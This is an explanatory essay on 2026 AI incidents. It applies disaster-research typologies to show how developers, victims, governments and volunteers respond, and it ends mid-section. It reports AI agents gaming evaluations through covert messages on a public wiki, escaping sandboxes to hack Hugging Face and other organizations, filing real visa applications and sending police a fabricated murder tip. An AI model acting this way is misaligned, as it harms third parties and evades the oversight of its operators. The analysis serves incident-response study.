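# Who responds to an AI incident, and how official and self-organized responders coordinate

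## What an AI incident is and who is in a position to respond

An AI incident is an event in which the behavior or use of an AI system causes harm, or breaches limits that people set to prevent harm. Responding to one means stopping it, limiting the damage and getting things working again. No single body has that job. An incident can begin in one company's test environment, cause damage on another company's servers, come to light through outside researchers, and then reach a government that can't directly observe either company's machines. Since the late 1940s, sociologists have studied situations like this, where many parties act at once on partial knowledge, mostly in tornadoes, fires, plane crashes and chemical releases. Their concepts describe how official and self-organized responders find each other and divide the work. The AI incidents of 2026 are a chance to see how far those concepts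 apply to AI.

Most of the prominent ones involved agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. The agents belonged to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Several had been working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where testers can run a model without exposing other systems to it. These are the main cases:

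- Between May and July, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board for cheating on their evaluations, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.
- In July, OpenAI models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's technical report.
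- At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, PBS reported.
- On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas.
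- In October, Anthropic and the authorities disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, the subject of ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).
- That month Anthropic also disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

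All six arose while a developer or a government institute was training or testing a model, but in everyday use the term "AI incident" covers far more. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Other catalogs define the term more narrowly. In June the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models over security concerns. *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classifies the event as a plausible future harm rather than an incident because nobody had yet been harmed. By that test, an agent that breaks out of its limits and hurts no one is hard to classify.

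### The AI system as source

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that does fit such an agent. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary guidance, chiefly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI.

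An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These policies and controls are the ones the operator imposed to limit the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An event can qualify even if it harms no one outside the operator's organization.

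A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that crosses a boundary has caused a full incident, even if it does no damage. A near-miss would be, for example, a tester's discovery that the boundary had stood open for a week without any agent crossing it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, use the term more loosely, for cases that reveal a poorly controlled risk even though no harm followed. They would alert other countries and developers that the same risk could reach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for collecting reports because, according to normal accident theory, a body of work about failure in complex technologies, severe incidents become inevitable over time, and audits before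 release will not catch them all.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the incident, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. A control incident can also involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes payments or moves machinery without authorization.

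Three cases illustrate the distinction. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model reads and obeys as an instruction. The model may act against its operator's wishes, but because an adversary directed it, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is a target in this case, even if it goes on to damage something else.

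Stealing a model means copying the trained parameters (the "weights") that make it work. The theft is a cybersecurity incident with an unusually valuable target. It is also a control incident if an AI agent copied the weights out on its own initiative.

The visa applications are the reverse case. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. The State Department said that its systems were never compromised, so there was no cybersecurity incident. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right, since the agencies give unauthorized interactions with outside parties as an example of one.

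The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions barred purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). So the model broke no written rule about forms. Whether this was a control incident depends on how "implicit" in the definition is read, and on whether one false tip that the police flagged as spam is "significant". Inventing a witness in a murder case plausibly breaches an implicit limit on almost any test. But a definition based on what the operator would obviously have wanted gives the operator wide discretion over what to call an incident.

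The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because the affected organization cannot see whether an agent's actions were "uninstructed". Hugging Face could see an intrusion, but not whether a criminal had ordered it. The definition is therefore more useful for classifying events afterwards than in the first hours, when responders have to choose whom to call. That choice matters because a criminal will not help clean up, but the operator of an agent in a control incident may hold its logs and can often switch it off.

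NIST's *AI Incident Management* makes a similar division, planning one workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. At the same workshop in May, Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) noted that AI can also be used to deceive, either by an attacker (with a more persuasive phishing message) or by a defender (with a decoy).

### Emergency, crisis and disaster

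The word "incident" does not indicate scale. Disaster researchers grade events by who responds as much as by the damage. *Sociology of Disasters* (Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer, 2021) defines an emergency as a narrow event, such as a house fire or a small chemical release, that fire, police and medical services train for and handle without much public involvement. In a disaster, a community or some larger part of society suffers losses and cannot carry on its routines, and both members of the public and official agencies converge to help. A catastrophe can hit many communities or several countries at once. It exceeds what planners foresaw, and outside help runs short because whole regions are affected.

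"Crisis" is not a level on this scale. Peek and colleagues use the word in passing for what follows when a hazard strikes. Crisis management researchers generally use it to mean a situation in which leaders face a serious threat and have to decide quickly with poor information. In that sense, a company can be in crisis over an event that is not an emergency for anyone else.

The grades are ideal types, so an event need not show every feature of a grade to belong to it. Peek and colleagues class the COVID-19 pandemic as a catastrophe although it did negligible damage to buildings, which is a useful precedent for software incidents, since they seldom cause physical damage. Even so, none of the six incidents above was a disaster, because no community lost its routines. The Hugging Face intrusion was at most an emergency, and the visa applications hardly qualified as one.

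Yet outside researchers got involved in the wiki case without being asked, which this scheme treats as a mark of disasters. This probably happened because a swarm of agents on a half-abandoned wiki had no equivalent of the fire department that handles a house fire, so whoever noticed had to work out what to do. The lack of a designated responder is the best reason for applying disaster research to events this small.

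The choice of label also has consequences. OpenAI classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system does not do what people intended, and likened it to cases it had already made public. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such episodes, Nolan reported. California officials said that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

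### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded by leading developers, distinguishes among information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, though people often discuss reporting as if it were a response. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority within a set time after a qualifying incident, and it usually runs one way, from company to regulator. Response is the work of containing an incident, reducing the harm and recovering, in real time and with information moving in every direction.

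Reporting an incident is different from responding to it, and a company could report promptly without ever responding. Anthropic did both in October. It reported the visa applications to the government, and it responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring works, a step that Bot Mutiny describes.

FMF rightly warns policymakers not to treat a duty to report incidents as a substitute for the ability to respond to them. Its advice against deadlines too short for thorough analysis may also be sound, though one would expect it from a body that represents the companies facing those deadlines. FMF lists only internal teams and affected parties as key actors in a response. The list should also include those who notice incidents, because a response cannot begin until someone does. GovAI finds that the public learned of the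 recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

### Access, authority and expertise

Five parties recur in these cases: the affected organization, the developer, governments, independent researchers, and the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and many companies depend on. They have no settled division of labor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, leaves clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users to future work.

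What each party can do depends on its access, legal authority and expertise. Access is the ability to inspect and change a system, and an incident usually involves two systems, the AI and whatever it damaged. Legal authority is the power to make someone else act. Expertise is the knowledge needed to interpret the evidence.

| Party | Access | Legal authority | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization hit | Its own systems and logs, not the model | Over its own systems | Its own systems |
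| Developer | The model and its logs, not the damaged systems | Over its own staff and, by contract, its customers | The model's behavior |
| Governments | Little, unless a developer grants it or a law compels it | Orders, investigations, penalties | Uneven, strongest in a few specialist bodies |
| Independent researchers | Public traces, or what a developer allows | None | Often high |
| Open-source maintainers | The code they look after, not the copies that others run | None beyond their own project | That code |

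No row in the table is full, but the developer's comes closest because only the developer can take some measures. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the center of it and held back its largest planned training run, according to a second letter from Rep. Casar's office. But the developer sees only what happens in its own systems. Gomez and Machado point out that a developer who sees its model's weights being stolen is unlikely to see any of the harm that follows.

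Governments can have strong legal authority over an AI model, but they depend on the company to shut it off. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and that the company shut them off for everyone, arguing that it had no other way to comply. Without a formal order, officials can only ask. For example, Casar's second letter to Anthropic repeats a question from August 10 that the company's reply had not addressed.

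Researchers cannot shut down an AI system or order others to act. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that outside groups investigating OpenAI have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The table covers models that somebody still controls. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, so the most useful entry in the developer's row no longer applies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the escapes from sandboxes. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. Responders to a real outbreak of that kind would have no company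 they could ask to shut the model down.

A single body can also belong in two rows. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran its test, the institute was both a government body and the operator, while a private company had made the model. The official guidance also serves some rows better than others. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The three agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for their reports, but they wrote the guidance for those who run agents. A company that finds a stranger's agent on its servers will get little instruction from it.

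### Detection, attribution and notification

Because the resources are scattered, information takes time to get from the party that has it to the party that needs it. The detection delay is the time from the start of an event until someone notices it, the attribution delay is the time until someone identifies its source, and the notification delay is the time until those affected hear of it.

In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted its tip on July 18. Anthropic detected it about ten weeks later, in late September, and told the police in early October. Because Anthropic found the tip in its own model's activity, it detected the incident and identified its source at the same time. The police had already flagged the tip as spam without learning that it came from an AI model. They criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model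 sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip, so a stricter notification deadline would have saved a week or two at most.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced the breach. The public learned a few days later that OpenAI's models were responsible, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*.

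The order was different again on the German wiki. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents began posting there on May 24 and a moderator noticed on June 2. Independent researchers publicly named the source only in early September. They also found that the activity had stopped abruptly on June 22, after visits from addresses with ties to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had recognized the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI took about four weeks to identify the agents, while everyone else took more than three months.

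## Four kinds of responding organization

Shortening those delays takes organized work, and in most of the 2026 cases nobody had decided beforehand who would do it. Disaster sociologists found the same problem in towns hit by floods and tornadoes, where fire crews worked alongside church groups, building firms and newly formed committees. The usual classification of such responders comes from the Disaster Research Center, a group of sociologists that began at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware.

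Two of them, Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli, published the scheme in 1968. It crosses two distinctions. An organization's tasks during the emergency may be its usual ones or unusual ones, and its members may keep their old working relationships or form new ones. That gives four types, each with a stock example in the Center's papers:

- An established organization does its usual tasks within its usual structure. Police officers who direct traffic around the area a tornado has hit are the standard case.
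- An expanding organization does its usual tasks within a new, enlarged structure. The Red Cross has a few permanent local officials, who after a hurricane supervise a crowd of volunteers running a shelter.
- An extending organization does unusual tasks within its usual structure. A construction company does this when it sends its crews and machines to dig through debris during a rescue.
- An emergent group has new tasks and a new structure. During a flood, a city manager, a county civil defense director, a highway patrol representative and a major from the Army's engineers might form an ad hoc group to coordinate the whole response.

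An emergent organization can consist entirely of people who hold official posts, as the last example does. Whether a task is usual depends on its purpose as well as the activity. Construction workers dig every day, but they don't normally dig for survivors, so a construction company that does this is an extending organization.

### What the typology rests on and what it predicts

*A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) draws on more than 100 community disasters that the Center had studied over seven years. By 1976 the Center had made 301 field studies, including 19 of civil disturbances and 95 of community emergency planning, according to *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1976). The interviewers mostly talked to middle- and top-level officials, for about two hours each, and usually took them through their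 actions step by step.

This fieldwork is extensive but skewed toward established organizations. Saunders (1984), who went back to the transcripts for *Disaster and the Social Order*, points out that the Center's researchers sought out people from these organizations because they expected them to be involved and found them available and cooperative. The researchers recorded emergent groups when information about them turned up on site. The evidence is therefore thinnest on emergent groups, which had no office for researchers to call.

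An organization's type predicts when it will respond. Dynes and colleagues found that established organizations act first because they already have staff, equipment and ways of finding out what is needed. Expanding organizations usually come next. If an urgent need still seems neglected, companies, churches and schools may take on work they don't normally do to meet it, and people who belong to no organization may form one.

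It also predicts what each type will find hard. An expanding organization has a clear mandate, but its small core has to get many newcomers working together. An extending organization has people and machinery but must work out what it is supposed to do with them. An emergent group may have to settle all of this at once, during the emergency.

A good deal of the friction between responders starts with established organizations. Dynes and Aguirre (1976), in *Organizational Adaptation to Crises*, trace it to two ways of coordinating work. Under coordination by plan, people follow schedules and rules set in advance and are penalized for departing from them. Under coordination by feedback, people adjust as they share new information. Uncertainty and a mix of occupations or unfamiliar tasks favor feedback, and a disaster brings all of these. Police and fire departments normally run on plans, so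 their way of working clashes with that of nearly everyone around them. They have trouble using volunteers and tend to refuse unfamiliar tasks, which others then have to take on.

Dynes and Aguirre took this theory from research on ordinary organizations to explain what the Center had already seen, so it is less well tested than the typology. If it applies to AI incidents, a corporate security team with a written procedure for intrusions would probably handle an intrusion well but respond badly to an email from a stranger who has been reading a public wiki and thinks the intruder is somebody's test model.

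### Domain, tasks, resources and activities

The typology sorts organizations that already exist. Gary Kreps, the third author of the 1972 report, went on to ask how an organization comes into being during a disaster. He argued that it needs four elements and exists only once all four are present:

- The domain is the part of the emergency that the organization is responsible for, as its members and outsiders understand it. A hospital's domain is saving lives, and in a disaster it stops checking whether patients can pay.
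- Tasks are the agreed division of labor for covering the domain.
- Resources are people, with their skills and knowledge, and material things such as vehicles, buildings and telephones.
- Activities are what people actually do together.

Tasks are what people have agreed should happen, and activities are what an observer can see happening. Dynes and colleagues suggest using the gap between the two as a rough measure of how well a response is working.

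The four elements can appear in any order, which gives 24 possible sequences. The sequence in management textbooks is domain, tasks, resources, activities. Kreps scored each sequence by how closely it matches the textbook one, with one point for each of the six pairs of elements that is in the textbook order. The textbook sequence scores 6 and its exact reverse scores 0.

Kreps then coded 423 organized responses from 15 disasters, using 1,062 of the Center's interviews. Saunders divided them into 371 by existing organizations and 52 by emergent groups. Existing organizations started with a domain in 242 cases (65%) and followed the full textbook sequence in 162. Emergent groups started with a domain in 13 cases (25%) and followed the textbook sequence in three. They started with resources in 28 cases, more than half, meaning that people or equipment were on hand before anyone had decided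 what they were for. They started with activity in seven.

One of those seven ran in exactly the reverse of the textbook order. Two days after an earthquake badly damaged a city and one of its suburbs, a man walked into the downtown search and rescue office and offered to help with anything. The office was about to make a list of the homes in the suburb, where it presumed about 100 people were dead or missing.

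1. The man and three city secretaries began telephoning local people to ask about them. This was activity, without a plan or a title.
2. They got the use of a hotline that someone had set up for the civil defense office. This was their main resource.
3. They worked out a division of labor. They broadcast the missing people's names by radio, asked residents to call the hotline if they had seen any of them, and crossed off each name they could verify. These were the tasks.
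4. Others came to recognize the operation as the city's clearing house for missing persons. Only now did the group have a domain.

Three days after the first broadcast, they had cleared every name on the original list. They passed the remaining inquiries to the Salvation Army, the secretaries returned to their regular jobs, and the man went home.

The group could form because no organization was responsible for the job. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) lists compiling the names of the missing among the tasks that no local agency normally has, along with large-scale search and rescue and handling large numbers of dead. In the summer of 2026, working out which company's agents had been posting on a stranger's website was a similar job. The people who did it were reading logs and page histories well before anyone could have named an office responsible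 for such work.

A responder may also have a domain on paper and not know it. In another of Saunders's cases, a civil defense office had designated the director of a regional research laboratory as emergency health director, but the current director was new and had never heard of the appointment. He found out two days after an earthquake, when the office contacted him. He then took charge of about 30 nurses, and together they worked out a procedure for typhoid vaccination that eventually delivered 38,000 shots. He was a formal responder from the start, because a plan had fixed his role before the earthquake, but that made no difference for the first two days.

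In Kreps's full set, responses that began closer to the textbook order of acquiring elements were more likely to last until they had met the need. Saunders found no such link among the 52 emergent groups. Half of those groups lasted that long, and 11 were absorbed by another organization. With 52 cases and about two dozen variables, the study cannot rule out a link, but the cases are evidence against the older view that groups like the telephone volunteers are barely organized.

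### AI responders in the typology

Classifying AI responders takes more judgment than classifying fire departments, because few AI responders have handled incidents often enough to have a usual way of working.

| Responder | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security team of the organization hit | Established | It detects and contains intrusions every day, and the first steps are much the same whether a person or an AI agent is behind them |
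| Developer's safety team | Extending | It normally tests and monitors its own company's models; tracing what one did to strangers, and warning them, is new work for the same staff |
| State emergency office | Expanding | It coordinates other agencies as a matter of routine, but would have to bring in AI specialists from outside |
| Evaluation institute turned investigator | Extending | The same staff who run planned tests now have to reconstruct an unplanned event |
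| Volunteers who search public data | Emergent | They come together over one event, without a mandate or a prior division of labor |

Some of these classifications depend on how the task is defined. A safety team that shuts off its own model is doing its usual job, and it becomes an extending organization only when it has to call the Philadelphia police about an invented witness. If such calls become routine, the team will become an established organization. The volunteers are emergent only if their group formed for the purpose. An existing research group that drops its normal projects to investigate a wiki is extending.

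The state office's classification is the most hypothetical. A California office that waited for a mandatory report would not have expanded even in response to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Of the five responders, only the victim's security team is established. It can expel an agent but cannot switch it off, so even small AI incidents involve the other types of responder.

### Hard cases

Much of the world's software depends on code that one person maintains. A lone maintainer is hard to place in the typology because half of it concerns relationships among members. Kreps defines tasks as a division of labor and activities as things people do jointly, which suggests that a maintainer working alone is a resource that has not yet become an organization. The county coroner in another of Saunders's cases was in much the same position after a tornado. He was a funeral director with no office, staff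 or morgue, and his normal duty was to sign autopsies that hospital pathologists had completed. The town's only hospital could not handle the number of dead, and within hours he was running a temporary morgue with two pathologists, an embalmer, a Marine recruiter and some rooms at the YMCA. A maintainer makes a similar change when strangers help repair a serious flaw. The result is an expanding organization if the repair is ordinary maintenance, but it is closer to an emergent group if the helpers must also warn thousands of unknown users.

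The typology also doesn't record whether a responder caused the event and has an interest in how others describe it. Dynes and Quarantelli complained that planners usually picture responders safely outside the damaged area, and seldom consider an organization that has been hit itself and must respond anyway. But an organization hit by a tornado did not cause it, while an AI developer may have to respond to damage caused by its own model. The typology would class OpenAI quarantining its own model and a hospital treating the injured alike, as usual tasks in a usual structure.

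The idea of a domain works better here because a domain needs acceptance from two sides. Members have to regard the job as theirs, and outsiders have to accept that, for instance by sending information or lending equipment. In 36 of Saunders's 52 emergent groups, the members' own claim clearly came first and outsiders accepted it afterwards. A developer that announces an investigation of its own model has claimed the job, but outsiders have good reason to withhold acceptance until someone independent can check the logs. David Krueger makes roughly this point in his complaint about access to OpenAI.

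The third hard case is a responder that uses AI agents. In Kreps's scheme, which dates from the 1980s, only people can perform activities, so agents would count as material resources, like bulldozers. That is adequate for an agent that searches a log file on request, but it works less well for a team of five that sets 200 agents to work overnight. The five have to divide up the work, check the results and reconcile conflicting findings, much as Red Cross officials do with large numbers of volunteers. The typology separates old structures from new ones largely because new ones take more coordinating, so it seems more sensible to call the team an expanding organization, even though it has hired nobody. The agents still cannot hold a domain. If one of them exceeds its instructions, the team is responsible and may have its own control incident to deal with.

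### Objections

Critics often complain that the four types are static, while real organizations change during an event. Linn (1986) describes a police department that changed within about a day.

The case, which Linn took from Kreps's files for *Disaster and the Restructuring of Organization*, began as a flood slowly covered a city's downtown. The police directed traffic until the streets went under water, and then they had nothing to do. Some citizens with boats had started taking people out of buildings, and the police joined in with a few boats of their own. More boats and drivers arrived from private owners, the fire department, the military and a federal land agency. The next morning local leaders declared the evacuation a police responsibility, which fire officials briefly questioned. The police set up a system only after that declaration, to dispatch and refuel boats and take people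 on to shelters. They moved about 5,000 people in three or four days. The police, an established organization, had taken on an unfamiliar task and a new structure. Their domain, responsibility for the evacuation, came third, after activity and resources.

The typology's defenders can answer that they expected this. Dynes and Quarantelli propose that the more stress an established organization is under, the more likely it is to shift to one of the other three types, and Dynes and Aguirre note that a large bureaucracy can show all four at once in different departments. Linn found that 22 of the organizations that provided mental health services after a tornado changed their domain, tasks, resources or activities a total of 57 times in 18 months. This answer is fair, but if the types are phases, then "OpenAI was an extending organization" means little unless one specifies the team and the week.

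Dynes and Aguirre raise a different objection to the typology, which Dynes had helped to devise. They argue that calling a group emergent only labels it, and that researchers who stop there end up treating such groups as anomalies that ordinary sociology cannot explain. Their account of plan and feedback tried to do better. Webb (1999), in *Individual and Organizational Response to Natural Disasters and Other Crisis Events*, argues that the typology is still useful for framing research questions. The claim is modest, and Webb made it at a session honoring Dynes and Quarantelli, but it is probably right. The typology is more useful for deciding what to ask about a responder than for explaining what the responder did.

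The most important objection for AI is that the Center built the typology on natural disasters, mostly in the United States. Its monograph *The Functioning of Expanding Organizations in Community Disasters* assumes an event with little warning, a rapid onset and wide destruction, which fits an earthquake but not agents posting on a wiki for four weeks. Peek and colleagues connect this emphasis on sudden events to the field's early military funding and practical aims, which drew attention away from slower disasters such as famines and epidemics. They add that early researchers, who were trying to correct myths about panic and looting, tended to emphasize cooperation and overlook conflict and inequality.

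In reply, Quarantelli could point by 1993 to more than 535 field studies by the Center, covering both natural and technological disasters, and to research in three dozen countries. That breadth helps answer the charge of American bias, but it does less to show that the findings apply to AI, because most of these events had a visible location and struck a community that broadly agreed on what had to be done. Dynes and Quarantelli distinguish a consensus crisis, such as a flood, from a conflict crisis, such as a riot, and expect organizations to behave differently in the two, especially in how they communicate. An AI incident can be either. The parties may all want the agent stopped but still disagree about who should see the logs, whether the event was serious, and whether the public needs to know.

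## The organization that is hit

In a sudden disaster, the people on the spot act before any organization does, although the typology predicts that established organizations act first. An immediate responder is anyone who is present when an event strikes and acts before organized help arrives. After an earthquake, immediate responders are usually relatives, neighbors and passers-by, who dig with their hands and whatever tools they can find. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that such people carry out most of the early rescues. By a widely repeated estimate, the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan trapped about 35,000 people who could not free themselves. Neighbors and relatives rescued about 27,000 of them, and firefighters, police and soldiers rescued the rest.

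Neighbors do most of the rescuing because they are close by. An organization hit by a computer intrusion is in a similar position, since its staff can see the damaged machines and may disconnect them without asking anybody. Unlike the neighbors in Kobe, the staff may be professionals. "Immediate" describes where a responder is when the event begins, so a company's security team can be both an immediate responder and an established organization.

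The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is a good test of whether the finding carries over to AI incidents, because many of the parties have written about it. The security site breached.company counts four independent accounts. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the software firm JFrog each published one, and the fourth is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that it contributed to Hugging Face's account and worked with METR and Redwood on theirs.

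### Detection and containment

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Agents taking the test got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and went looking for them. On July 9 they set up a base on a server that belonged to neither company. They first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Saturday. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrative access to several clusters, or groups of servers, less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code on one of those machines.

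Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of this at the time. The company's most detailed record is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that record by the IT company noze, explains that several layers of security produced signals, but nothing raised their priority or combined them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), had credited an AI-assisted alert system with linking the signals. Both accounts can be true if the link came late. The weekend may have contributed, since one of the fixes the company announced was to make sure a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

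The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut network access. The team closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials (the keys and tokens that give access to a system). The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Staff used AI agents to go through it, switching to an open-weight model when commercial models blocked the requests. The company estimates that this took hours, when it would usually take days.

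Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 16 it told the public and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model the system used.

So far this matches the earthquake pattern. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

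### Two investigations of one event

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On July 17, after learning of the breach, it asked whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Responders traced it to the hacking test and began shutting the test down that afternoon. They saw no connection to Hugging Face.

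The connection came on July 20, through routine work by OpenAI's responders. The agents had been storing material in somebody's account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The responders preserved the files from that account, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

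A shared credential is suggestive but does not prove much by itself, because some of the keys the agents used had been publicly accessible and an unrelated intruder could have found them too. The case was much stronger because Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably responsible, and it told the public on July 21.

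### The three delays

The delays are measured from the start of the event, which the accounts date differently. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarized by noze, begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dated the intrusion from July 11, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters investigation. The dates differ because the agents were setting up on other people's machines on July 9 and got into Hugging Face's on July 11.

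| Milestone | Date (UTC) | Days from July 9 | Days from July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face has cut the agents off | July 13, 14:14 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Hugging Face tells its users and the public | July 16 | 7 | 5 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| The two companies identify the source | July 20 | 11 | 9 |
| OpenAI tells the public | July 21 | 12 | 10 |

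July 11 is the fairer starting point for judging Hugging Face. From then, its detection delay was at most 2.4 days, because it must have noticed the agents before it cut them off. The attribution delay was nine days. The notification delay was five days for Hugging Face's users, who needed to hear of the breach, and nine for Hugging Face itself, which needed to hear whose agents were behind it. Some holders of accounts on other services waited longer. On July 28 OpenAI said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was still notifying service owners.

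Attribution came a week after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, but it still mattered for more than assigning blame. Containment had protected only Hugging Face. The agents' test program was still in use, and on July 19 agents were still taking control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nothing Hugging Face did on its own servers could have stopped them from attacking another company in the meantime. Only OpenAI could shut the test down, and for six days after July 13 it did not know that it needed to.

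### Where the accounts differ

The most contentious disagreement is over who noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it on its own servers when the two teams connected. A reader could easily have concluded that the companies found the intrusion independently.

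Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of July 16. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. The technical report OpenAI published in August largely supports Reuters on this point. The July 19 alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and the link to Hugging Face was discovered through the exchange about credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main takeaways that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened.

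OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving well before this, but Hugging Face was the first to discover that they had broken into another company. An alert on June 27 led OpenAI's responders to a test whose agents were using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrative control of it.

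Sources also give three dates for the companies' first contact. OpenAI's technical report gives July 17, Willison's timeline of the conference talk gives July 16, and Wolf and three other people told Reuters that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20. Wolf may not have counted a customer's inquiry as contact.

It is harder to establish when the FBI knew. Hugging Face said in its post that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies by July 16, but it did not name them. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the FBI was among them and had heard from Hugging Face before OpenAI made contact about its agents. The FBI declined to comment. On July 29, Forlini (2026) still listed the question as open in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement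 but gave no date that would settle the order.

### Why it took so long to connect them

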